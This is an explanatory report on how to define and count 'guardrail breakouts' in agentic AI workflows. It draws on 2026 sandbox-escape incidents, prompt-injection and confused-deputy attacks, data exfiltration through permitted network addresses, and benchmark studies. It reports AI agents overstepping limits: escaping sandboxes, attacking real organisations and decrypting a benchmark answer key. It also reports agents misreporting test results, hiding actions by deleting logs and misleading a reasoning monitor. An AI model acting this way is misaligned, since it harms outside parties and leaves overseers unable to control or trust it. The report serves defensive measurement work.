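# Measuring guardrail breakouts in agentic AI workflows

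## What a guardrail breakout is and how it differs from a jailbreak

A guardrail breakout happens when an autonomous AI system exceeds the limits its operator set, despite a safeguard meant to enforce them. The operator is whoever sets up the system and grants it access, such as a company with an automated help desk or a laboratory that tests models. Some breakouts resemble an escape from a sealed room, but others look like ordinary office work, such as sending a file to the wrong address or deleting a log.

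In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed within about two weeks that AI systems under test had acted against real outsiders. OpenAI's systems escaped an isolated test environment and, according to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of real organisations from a test environment that had been mistakenly connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its test systems internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) highlights this difference between access through misconfiguration and access given deliberately. The definition of a breakout determines whether all three count as the same kind of event and what any published breakout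 rate means.

### Agents and agentic workflows

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a payment system or a shell (the text interface for running commands on a computer). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a loop in which software sends the model a prompt, reads the output, runs any tool call it specifies, and puts the result into the next prompt. A chatbot's output usually has consequences only if a person acts on it, whereas an agent's software acts on the output itself.

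An agentic workflow is a task that one or more agents carry out, together with their tools, data and permissions. Larger workflows often have a coordinating agent, which divides the task, instructs the other agents and combines their work. Some systems create sub-agents on their own as the work requires, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

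This makes the model a poor unit of analysis. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) argue that safety and security emerge from the interaction of models, coordinating software, tools and data, and are not fixed attributes of any one model. A weakness in one component, such as unchecked data from a tool, can cause harm several steps later. Their published dataset therefore stores 10,796 runs of a research assistant, each with its inputs, outputs and intermediate tool calls. The full record of a run is called its trajectory, and most of what follows about breakouts concerns trajectories.

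### Who directs the workflow

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the security risks of agents into three categories. In user misuse, a person with legitimate access directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. In model misbehaviour, the agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for. External attackers have no legitimate access, so they reach the agent through the files, tools and web pages it uses, or attack the conventional software around it.

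Making AI models more capable reduces some risks of misbehaviour and can increase others. Stronger models misread situations and make obvious errors less often than weaker ones, but they are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and has seen one identify the benchmark it was running on and decrypt the answer key.

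A malicious user gains most when the agent has more privileges than the user. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a trusted component that carries out a request for someone who could not have performed the action directly. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, studied a similar pattern by giving twenty researchers two weeks with live agents that had email accounts and shell access. The study distinguished each agent's owner, who administers it, from non-owners, who can only talk to it. Agents obeyed non-owners anyway, sometimes with destructive results. The study shows that such failures exist but does not report how often they occur. Its setup also went against the agent framework's advice not to let several people talk to one agent.

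Outsiders typically attack an agent through prompt injection. They plant instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. NIST calls this the indirect form because a third party mounts the attack and the user is often the victim. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack on databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine handles commands and stored data differently, so programmers can make sure a hostile entry is treated only as data. A language model doesn't separate the two, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix the problem. The practical response is to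 restrict what an agent can do while it handles a stranger's text. One rule that David C cites lowers the agent's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text.

An outsider is most dangerous when controlling the coordinating agent, because the other agents treat its instructions as legitimate. The takeover can start elsewhere, though. Anthropic warns that if a coordinating agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than a raw web page, planted instructions gain trust as they are passed up. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say more generally that when one agent fully trusts another, anyone who compromises the trusted agent can affect the one that trusts it.

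The three categories can overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, instructions that looked like routine work but included sending credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the transfer in 24 of 25 repetitions. The user meant no harm, the agent did as its user asked, and the attacker never interacted with the system directly. When classifying such a case, it is better to record separately who wrote the instructions and who delivered them.

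### The layers of guardrail

A guardrail is anything meant to keep an agent within its limits. The layers below are listed from the model outwards, and they differ more in what kinds of things they can stop than in quality.

Training and written instructions shape what an agent tends to do, but they don't limit what it can do, because a model's output is probabilistic. These defenses have become fairly strong. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts. But attackers can usually try again, and when they had 100 attempts and could adapt, they succeeded in 5–6% of cases.

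Classifiers are separate models that inspect inputs, outputs or proposed actions and block the suspicious ones. The classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode stops roughly 83% of "overeager" actions, those that go beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. It can only catch what looks out of place, and nothing did in the February exercise because the instruction came from the user. NIST also warns that a classifier built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

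Permission rules specify which tools, files and accounts the agent may use. An agent that can read a database but not write to it cannot corrupt it, however badly the model behaves. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on this and neighbouring layers, and the results vary greatly with how the rules are written. In one system, a strict check before every tool call cut attackers' success from 74.6% to zero, provided that the checking software stayed intact. Lists of forbidden commands fare much worse. In a test of 1,709 such lists from public code, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of evasion. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that if the system checks a permission only at start-up, an old "allow" can stay in force after the reason for it has gone.

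Human approval may be the safeguard that weakens most with use, even though it looks like the safest. Claude Code originally asked its user before every write, shell command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they gave each one. Approval also works only if the user understands the request. Most office workers can't judge a shell command as developers generally can, so Anthropic confined Cowork, its agent for general office work, to a fixed sandbox instead of relying on frequent approval requests.

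That enclosure is the outermost layer. A sandbox confines the agent's code to a closed-off part of a computer, and network limits restrict which addresses the code can reach. Both work the same way whoever is directing the workflow, so credentials kept out of the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. But a sandbox does not control how an agent uses the access it has been given. Cowork's network limits allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs, and a third party showed that planted instructions could send a user's files to a stranger's account that way. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. It now treats each entry on a list of allowed addresses as permission for everything the agent can do there. Isolation can also make breakouts harder to measure, because Cowork's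 isolation blocked customers' security-monitoring software.

### Four elements of a breakout

An event is a breakout when it has four elements: a boundary between what the operator has and has not authorised the workflow to do, a guardrail meant to enforce that boundary, an action or sequence of actions that takes the workflow across it, and no permission from anyone entitled to give it.

The definition excludes harmful results that the operator wanted, because the workflow crossed no boundary and the event is misuse. It also excludes actions that no guardrail covered, where the fault lies in the design. An action that the sandbox stopped is worth recording, but as an attempt rather than a crossing. The definition refers to a "sequence of actions" because the steps in a harmful sequence can each look harmless. For example, it may be acceptable for a workflow to read a private file and to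 send messages, but not to send the file's contents in a message.

The first element covers boundaries that operators set in advance for kinds of action, while the fourth covers authority that people give case by case. If a user approves one write outside the project folder, that write is not a breakout. Approval given without reading the request also formally counts as authority, which is uncomfortable, so a careful investigator would flag approvals that nobody seems to have read.

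Approval must also come from someone with the authority to give it. In one case from Shapira and colleagues, a non-owner asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, and eventually offered to reset its whole local mail account. It double-checked, received a second approval, and reset the account, which cut off its access to its mail. Both approvals came from the non-owner. The procedure looked like human oversight, but the only person with authority over the account had no part in it.

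### Comparison with jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content or give help that it was trained to refuse. NIST classes it among direct prompting attacks, in which the model's user is the attacker and tries to get past a restriction on the model's output. Jailbreaks came to public attention with chatbots, and people still often use the word for any failure of AI safeguards. Jailbreaks and guardrail breakouts need separate names when they are measured, because they differ in nearly every way that affects a count.

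| | Jailbreak | Guardrail breakout |
|---|---|---|
| What does one count? | A reply: did the model produce what it should have refused? | A trajectory: did the workflow cross its boundary at any step? |
| What fails? | The model's training to refuse, or a filter on its output | Any layer from training to network limits, or the fit between layers |
| Does it need an attacker? | Yes, someone has to write the input | No, an agent may cross the boundary during an ordinary task |
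| Where does harm appear? | Mostly later, when a person uses the reply | In files, accounts, money or machines, often while the run continues |
| Can anyone undo it? | The operator can withhold a reply until someone has read it | Often inside a sandbox; seldom after it reaches other people's systems |

The last row needs a qualification because engineers have built sandboxes that can save the state of the machine and restore it on demand. One design in Rashidi's survey reversed every action in its own evaluation. But restoring a sandbox can't undo effects outside it. When a Claude model published a malicious software package during the 2026 incidents, the package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so that it was public.

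A jailbreak can easily occur without a breakout. If someone gets a chatbot with no tools to write forbidden instructions, the model has failed, but nothing else has changed. The distinction affects prize money at Pwn2Own, the hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, whose 2026 rules for attacks on coding agents exclude jailbreaks that cross no security boundary. Rashidi points out that even when a model has fully accepted an attacker's instructions, the attack achieves little if the surrounding system blocks them.

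Breakouts without a jailbreak are just as common in the guidance and test reports. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. No one has tricked the model, and it has not said anything it should have refused to say. If the operator had a rule to protect those updates, the agent has broken out. A model could get a perfect score on a jailbreak benchmark and still break out this way, because the benchmark does not test for it.

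A jailbreak can lead to a breakout. An agent's tools execute what the model outputs, so an input that stops the model from refusing also removes one layer between the attacker and the tools. NIST lists manipulating tool calls among the aims of direct prompting attacks, and Ghosh and colleagues describe how prompt injection can likewise turn planted text into an unintended and possibly dangerous tool action. How often a jailbreak leads to a breakout depends on the layers outside the model, so nobody can convert a jailbreak rate into a breakout rate without testing the whole workflow.

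A breakout could also lead to a jailbreak, through memory and instruction files. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could edit their own operating instructions. Anthropic expects text planted in an agent's lasting memory to become a growing problem, because the agent reloads that memory every time it starts. An agent that crosses its boundary and gains write access to such files could weaken the refusals of whichever agent reads them next.

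### Hard cases

A model can also reach outside systems because someone left the sandbox open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which models had accessed the systems of real organisations. A later search brought the total to seven runs and four incidents. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises. Anthropic contrasted this with the OpenAI case, in which agents used a previously unknown flaw to defeat their isolation, and judged its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment.

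These incidents are still breakouts by the four elements. Anthropic meant the isolation to enforce a boundary, and that boundary still applied when a misconfiguration made the isolation fail. No prompt said which systems were in scope, so the models had no stated boundary to respect. This is the strongest objection to calling the incidents breakouts, but it affects how much blame the models deserve, not whether the attacks were authorised. Anthropic had authorised attacks on invented companies and had no power to authorise an attack on a real one.

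The same incidents raise the question of how to treat an agent whose operator has told it that its surroundings are simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' stated reasoning, which was that they attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It withdrew much of that account in September, after its researchers reran the models from various points in the trajectories with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, mostly continued even when the researchers made the simulation less plausible, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The same model was much more likely to read single tool results as signs of a real system when it saw them without the earlier context. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but had assumed, almost without checking, that the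 company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often once the researchers added hints that it lacked authorisation.

So the definition of a breakout should not depend on what the agent believes about its situation. Investigators cannot observe that belief directly, and the agent's own account may be slanted towards finishing the task. That account can also mislead other guardrails. Anthropic found that a monitor designed to read models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The agent's belief still matters afterwards, in judging how serious a breakout was and what would prevent another, since an honest mistake calls for clearer instructions, while a model that explains away the evidence needs different training.

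Harm within granted permissions is the hardest of these cases, because an agent can have technical permission to do something that nobody authorised. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners imagine an agent that installs security patches and has write access to the whole file system. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, and every permission check passes. The deletion was unauthorised, but the organisation had no control in place to stop it, so the second element is missing and the event is a design failure with a harmful result.

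AISI's *Incident Report* describes a real case in which the guardrail that failed was the models' alignment training. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools for a cybersecurity exercise, and had switched off the model developers' misuse classifiers. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, some of them aimed at real people. The agents never tried to leave the sandbox, and nobody had told them to keep away from the public. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

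Nearly every commercial model has some safety training, so if all such training counts as a guardrail for every limit, the second element is almost always present and rules out very little. A reasonable restriction is to count training only where the operator was relying on it to enforce the particular limit, and preferably said so beforehand. AISI's explanation shows such reliance, though only in retrospect. The mail reset in *Agents of Chaos* does not qualify, because the researchers had deliberately removed restrictions on tools to see what would go wrong.

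### The narrow and the broad definition

Some people would count an event only if a working guardrail was defeated. The Zero Day Initiative's Pwn2Own rules take a similar approach, excluding harmless jailbreaks and attacks that work only when the user has switched the agent to an unsafe or permission-less mode. The advantage of this definition is that each event involves a specific guardrail fault that an engineer can reproduce, fix and retest. It also avoids mixing weaknesses in the sandbox with careless configuration.

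The narrow definition is weak because it counts only actions that defeat a guardrail. If an operator removed every guardrail, the count would fall to zero while the danger rose. The definition also leaves out the AISI actions and the open-sandbox incidents, which the people affected would have had difficulty telling apart from the OpenAI case.

The broad alternative counts any unauthorised effect as a breakout. It focuses on harm, and it fits the view of Ghosh and colleagues that safety covers accidents and benign errors as well as attacks. Investigators also don't have to argue about which guardrail someone had in mind. But the definition can count too many trivial events. Rashidi cites a study in which agents on ordinary tasks took harmless but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and a count that includes both an unrequested tidy-up of a folder and a break-in at another company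 is not much use. The definition is also vague, because many operators have never written down what they authorised, so two investigators could read the same trajectory and disagree.

The four-element definition falls between these. It requires a guardrail that someone intended to enforce a limit, but the guardrail need not have been working at the time.

| Case | Working guardrail defeated (narrow) | Four elements | Any unauthorised effect (broad) |
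|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents get out of an isolated environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude models use a connection left open by mistake | No | Yes | Yes |
| Files leave Cowork through a permitted address | Arguable: the limit worked as built, not as intended | Yes | Yes |
| AISI's agents misuse internet access they were given | No | Yes, if AISI was relying on training | Yes |
| A patching agent deletes firewall logs | No | No | Yes |

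The entries with an "if" or an "arguable" depend on what the operator intended, which is the main drawback of the middle position. An operator can avoid most of this problem by writing down in advance which guardrail is supposed to enforce each limit. After an event, the investigator then records whether that guardrail was working, misconfigured or missing. With this extra field, anyone who prefers the narrow or the broad count can recover it from the same records, and an operator who has switched the guardrails off can no longer report the result as an improvement.

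## Turning the boundary into events that can be counted

The four elements determine whether an event was a breakout. To count breakouts, an operator also needs rules that two people would apply in the same way to the same log, but most operators start with rules written in ordinary language. For example, "Pay only trusted suppliers" leaves open who counts as trusted, whether the bank account must match as well as the name, and which record is authoritative.

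A hypothetical company pays its suppliers through an agentic workflow. A reading agent extracts the details from each invoice, a checking agent compares them with the company's register of approved suppliers, and a payment agent submits the payment. A coordinating agent directs these three sub-agents. Each run handles one invoice, and the workflow makes 10,000 runs a month. The company has set four limits: the workflow may pay only approved suppliers, needs a human's approval for payments above $5,000, may not send email outside the company, and may not change its own logs.

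### Rules that a program can check

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns a written policy into checks on an agent's tool calls. Each rule has an identifier, a type, the tools it covers, a condition, and the policy sentence it enforces. The type matters most when information is missing. If the relevant fact is absent, a prohibition lets the call through because it blocks only while its condition holds, but a precondition stops the call because it blocks until its condition holds. The invoice company should therefore write "no payment above $5,000 until an approval is on record" rather than "no payment above $5,000 if a manager has refused it".

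Its four limits become five rules:

| Part of the boundary | Rule | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The account must be the one the register holds for the supplier on this invoice | Supplier register |
| Amount | Total payments on one invoice may not pass $5,000 without approval | Payment system's ledger |
| Approval | A named manager must have approved this invoice, amount and account, and each approval works once | Approval system |
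| Action | No agent may send email to an outside address | Mail server's records |
| Resource | Agents may add log entries but not edit or delete them | A copy of the log that no agent can write to |

The right-hand column excludes the agents' own accounts from the evidence. NOMOS takes facts only from tool results and from what the user typed, so it disregards an agent's claim that the user approved a transfer. Each approval in NOMOS can be used only once, and a retry needs a new one. Sometimes the deciding facts, such as who a recipient is or where a document came from, are in systems that the agent never sees. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate class of failure. Error messages don't help much either, because if a tool accepts a forbidden change without returning an error, the log shows an ordinary success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026)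 calls this a silent policy violation.

Limits on cumulative amounts need a running total. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. If it makes three purchases of $90 in one day, each passes its own check, but the $270 total breaks the policy. A rule on single payments therefore can't enforce a limit on their sum. The paper's cases are constructed, and it gives no figures on how often they happen. The total also has to be kept for the right entity. If one supplier appears in the register under two names, the ledger will hold two totals, each too low.

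Even a carefully written rule can be read in two ways. On a benchmark that simulates an airline's customer service, Yu, Kim and Choi found that 66.3% of an unguarded agent's state-changing calls (those that alter a booking or other record) broke the policy. The figure drops to 36.8% if the policy is read as letting one confirmation from the customer cover a batch of changes. The agent's behaviour was the same in both cases, so a violation rate means little unless the report also states how the policy was read.

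Translating clauses into rules also introduces plain errors. One clause was about checking that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the program produced the reverse, a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu, Kim and Choi caught the error by replaying the rules over recorded runs that had ended well, where this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. An operator who only wants to count violations could use the same replay, since a rule that fires constantly on good runs is probably wrong.

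### A permitted destination is not a permitted action

When files left Cowork for a stranger's account through Anthropic's own service, the network check tested only whether each request's destination was on the approved list. It did not check what the request did there or whose account received the files, so there were zero violations of the rule as written.

Reading the log more carefully could not have corrected that count. Anthropic notes that once planted text has steered an agent into such a transfer, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The repair added the missing condition that a request to Anthropic's service must carry the credential issued to that session. Anthropic put the check inside the sandbox's virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Measurements likewise have to be recorded where the deciding fact is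 still available.

Payments have the same gap. In a simulated bank, Yu, Kim and Choi enforced a policy that allowed payments to anyone the user had named or paid before. Across 288 pairings of a task with an attack, no money reached the attacker's account, and the attack success rate was 0.0%. But in 8 of them, the agent sent the injected payment to a payee already in the account's history. The policy permits that, but the user would still want to know. This is why the invoice company's recipient rule requires the account of the supplier on this invoice, even though allowing any account in the register would be easier to check.

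Tighter conditions block some legitimate actions. NOMOS also refused a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill itself, and the agent's success rate across all attack-free banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%.

### Five stages, with concealment recorded separately

With the rules written, each relevant log entry can carry one of five labels.

- **Probing** is an action that tests where the boundary lies or whether a guardrail is working, and that would not itself cross the boundary.
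- **An attempt** is an action that would cross the boundary if it worked.
- **A crossing** is an attempt that worked.
- **Use** means that the workflow acts on the access, data or money it obtained by crossing.
- **Harm** is a loss to the operator or to someone else.

Runs don't have to pass through all five. An agent can cross the boundary on its first try without probing, and a crossing may do harm directly or do none. Harm is the label least likely to come from the workflow's own log, because it often shows up weeks later as a complaint.

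Whether an event counts as probing or an attempt depends on what the agent did, not what it intended. An agent that reads the payment system's approval settings is probing. An agent that submits an unapproved payment "to see what happens" is making an attempt, because the money would have moved if nothing had stopped it. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within the scope of an assignment, has a useful rule that a verdict of violation must cite at least one tool call and the clause it violates. Private reasoning that leads to no action doesn't count.

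Concealment needs its own field because it can accompany any stage. An agent might disguise a probe as a routine lookup, delete a log line after a crossing, or leave a payment out of its final summary. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) treats concealment as a cause of missing data. Attempts and crossings go unrecorded, so their estimated rates are too low.

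The field should describe what the agent did, since a wrong report is not always a cover-up. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested coding agents on small programming tasks with hidden tests. In 11 of 36 steps, OpenAI's Codex CLI reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, but its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Codex had added a requirement that the task didn't ask for, and its report was accurate only for the tests it had written itself.

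### What a single count leaves out

Benchmarks count blocked attempts differently. *ScopeBench* counts a call that crosses the boundary as a violation even if the target returns an error. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate software through its graphical interface, counts every matching operation, whether it succeeds, fails or is blocked, and warns that the total doesn't show that any boundary failed. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, count only unauthorised effects on the outside world. A run with one blocked call would therefore score one under each of the first two methods and zero under the third.

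Bouke connects these conventions with a short equation. At any step of a run,

*e = a × b*

where *a* is the probability that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt, *b* is the probability that such an attempt takes effect, and *e* is the probability of a crossing. In one evaluation that recorded both, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and carried it out in 3. By run, that is 92% for attempts and 12% for crossings, so about one in eight of the runs with an attempt ended in a crossing. Someone who saw only the 12% could not tell this agent from a much more restrained one in a laxer environment. The split isn't a clean division of blame, as Bouke points out, because what an agent attempts depends partly on what the environment offers and on which earlier attempts failed.

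Few published evaluations allow the calculation. Of the 102 that Bouke audited, 23 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and 11 did so in a scored record. These numbers are approximate, because a second reader agreed with the coding of such distinctions only about three-quarters of the time. Incident reports are worse, because people usually write them after an attempt has succeeded and seldom record how many failed first.

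A count of zero crossings can mean that agents kept to their limits or that they had no opportunity to cross them. Ying and colleagues ran five models through simulated office and IT tasks, varying whether the agent's working memory still contained its limits and whether a forbidden action was available. Agents without their limits crossed in 55% of runs when the action was available and in none when it wasn't, because they had no way to cross. In ten further kinds of task, the rate was 62% without the limits and zero when the researchers restored them and left the action available. This second zero reflects a change in the agents' behavior, although in the original six kinds of task, agents with their limits intact still crossed in 9.33% of runs when the action was available.

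Dhuri's gate was a filter that blocked and logged forbidden requests, so it likewise fixed the crossing rate at zero. The log recorded that one of three agents had attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps.

Counting only bad outcomes misses the most crossings. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) looked for runs in which an agent skipped a required check but the outcome was still correct. For example, a customer says that a booking was made this morning, and the agent cancels it without looking up the date, but the customer was telling the truth. Such skipped checks occurred in 8–17% of otherwise successful runs that changed a record. Whether they are crossings depends on the rules. If the invoice company requires the agent to check the register before each payment, paying the right supplier without checking is a crossing, even though it causes no harm.

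Reviewers who judge a run by how it reads can miss forbidden changes. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which a customer-service agent made a change that the policy forbade. A language model acting as judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it was given to read, and a stronger judge passed 6. A two-line comparison caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change and whether one occurred. It used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether the task called for a change. A live operator has no such key and would have to use written rules instead.

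### Attempted and realised violations in a simulated bank

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) set out to measure attempts and effects separately in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. "Tool affordance" means that the model has a tool it could use to carry out an action, rather than only being able to talk about it. They tested two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting transfers to get round the limit. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026.

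The prompts were ordinary requests in five groups of 50, four of which added some pressure. Each model met each prompt in three set-ups: with no tools, with tools in a bank that recorded violations but let them complete, and with tools in a bank that blocked them. That makes 1,500 runs. With tools, the models attempted or completed a prohibited transfer at these rates:

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
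|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. Mistral did in up to 18% of cases in some groups, so the paper's summary overstates the result when it says both models complied perfectly in text. Llama refused in conversation but made the transfer when it had the tools to do so.

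The most quoted result is the gap between attempts and effects on the arithmetic prompts, where Llama attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. Yu, Carroll and Bentley conclude that enforcement suppressed about half of the unsafe actions. That figure is doubtful because they took the attempt rate from the bank that blocked violations and the effect rate from the bank that let them through, where every attempt should have succeeded. They also report 100 runs for this comparison, though each set-up had 50 per group. They most likely pooled the two banks. If 82 of 100 runs contained an attempt and half of those were in the permissive bank, the effect rate would be 41% regardless of how well the guardrail worked. Bouke cites the two rates as attempts and effects from the same runs, but the description by Yu, Carroll and Bentley does not support that.

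Yu, Carroll and Bentley call their argument from this gap the guardrail fallacy, and it doesn't depend on the number. When a guardrail blocks an action, no harm occurs and the system looks safe. But the absence of harm is evidence that the guardrail worked, not that the agent is safe. The agent attempted the action just as it would have without a guardrail, and it may do so again where the guardrail doesn't cover the action or is switched off. An evaluation that counts blocked actions as safe will therefore overrate the agent's safety.

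An attempt, however, may reflect a misreading of the rules rather than a lasting tendency, and Yu, Carroll and Bentley designed their prompts as stress tests and expect lower rates in routine use. An operator whose payment system has stopped every bad transfer also has good reason to trust the agent and payment system together, as long as neither changes. Attempts are therefore the number to watch before replacing a guardrail or moving an agent to a new setting, while crossings measure how well the current setup is working.

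### Choosing the denominator

A rate needs a denominator as well as a numerator. The obvious candidates are the numbers of actions, trajectories, tasks, agents and months of operation, which can differ by orders of magnitude.

**Counting per action** suits rules that apply to single calls, but a guardrail can change the number of calls as well as the number of violations. With NOMOS in place, violations in the airline test fell from 234 among 353 state-changing calls to 3 among 116. The rate fell 26-fold and the count 78-fold. Neither figure is easy to compare with a rate per run. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that a plain agent skipped a required check in 25.4% of its successful state-changing calls on airline tasks, well above the 8–17% of runs in *Near-Miss*, but the two papers also tested different agents.

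**Per trajectory.** A run with one crossing and a run with fifty both count once, which stops a single stubborn agent from dominating the result. *RecreationWorld* does the opposite and reports the mean number of attempts per run. The share of runs with a crossing also depends on how long the runs are. Suppose that every step carries a fixed probability *e* of a crossing and a total probability *h* that the run ends there, whether by a crossing, by finishing the task or by stopping safely. Bouke gives the probability of a crossing within *K* steps as

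*F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]*

With a 1% chance of crossing and a 1% chance of finishing at each step, *F* is about 9% for a limit of 10 steps and 43% for a limit of 100. The agent is the same, so a rate per trajectory needs its step limit beside it. (Attack success rates raise the same issue, since they climb when attackers can try again.)

Counting events per task reveals differences that an average hides. Im found forbidden changes in 11.1% of episodes without extra safeguards, but the rate was 19.3% for an airline and 0.8% for a retailer. Bouke worked out a more extreme case from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 evaluation tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there.

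In Dhuri's test, all five steps with an attempt came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The pooled rate across the three agents is 5 in 90, but it is 5 in 30 for OpenCode and 0 in 60 for the other two combined. Those five steps contained 11 separate blocked requests, so the numerator also depends on whether one counts steps or requests.

A monthly count helps an operator plan enough staff to handle the events, but it rises with volume. If the invoice company processes twice as many invoices, its monthly count will roughly double even if the agents haven't changed.

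When success is measured by stage, the denominator can be all runs or only those that reached the previous stage. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports both. Claude Opus 4.6's 29 successes at the last stage are 85% of the runs that reached the previous stage and 72% of all runs. Evaluators should choose the denominator before they see the results. Im fixed the denominators using only the tasks, so a run that seemed to end well couldn't drop out of the count.

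### One month of invoices

Suppose that the invoice company checks a whole month's records against its rules and finds nine entries of interest, from three runs.

| No. | Run | Entry | Stage | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2041 | Payment agent reads the approval settings, which its task does not require | Probing | No |
| 2 | 2041 | Payment agent submits $7,400 without approval, and the payment system rejects it | Attempt, blocked | No |
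| 3 | 2041 | Payment agent pays $3,700 on the same invoice | None by itself | No |
| 4 | 2041 | Payment agent pays the other $3,700 | Crossing (amount) | No |
| 5 | 5310 | Checking agent writes to an outside address, and the mail filter stops the message | Attempt, blocked | No |
| 6 | 7725 | Checking agent asks an outside address for missing bank details while the filter is down, and the message leaves | Crossing (email) | No |
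| 7 | 7725 | Payment agent pays $1,900 to the account named in the reply, which is not in the register | Crossing (recipient) and use | No |
| 8 | 7725 | Coordinating agent deletes the log line about the email, despite an instruction not to alter logs | Crossing (log) | Yes |
| 9 | 7725 | The real supplier complains that no money came, and the bank cannot recover it | Harm | No |

Entry 3 becomes a violation only when entry 4 takes the invoice total past $5,000. The payment system let both through because it checked each payment separately, not the invoice total. It let entry 7 through because it checked the supplier's name but not the account. Run 2041 did no harm, since the company owed the $7,400. Entry 8 is on the list only because the agents couldn't access one copy of the log.

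Every crossing began as an attempt, so there were six attempts (entries 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8) and four crossings. If 400 of the month's invoices were above $5,000, three rates follow:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one crossing | 2 of 10,000 | 0.02% |
| Attempts that became crossings | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Invoices above $5,000 that the workflow paid without the required approval | 1 of 400 | 0.25% |

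A manager might report that 99.98% of runs stayed within bounds, while an engineer might report that the guardrails failed two times out of three. Both would be right. The last rate is the one for judging the approval rule, because the other 9,600 invoices never tested that rule. With so few events, all three rates could easily be different next month.

Now suppose the company fixes the payment system so that it checks invoice totals and account numbers, and the agents behave exactly as before. Entries 4 and 7 become blocked attempts, and entry 9 disappears. The number of runs with a crossing falls from two to one, and the share of attempts that succeed falls from 67% to 33%. Runs with an attempt stay at three in 10,000 because the agents have not changed.

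## Testing whether an agent is able to leave its sandbox

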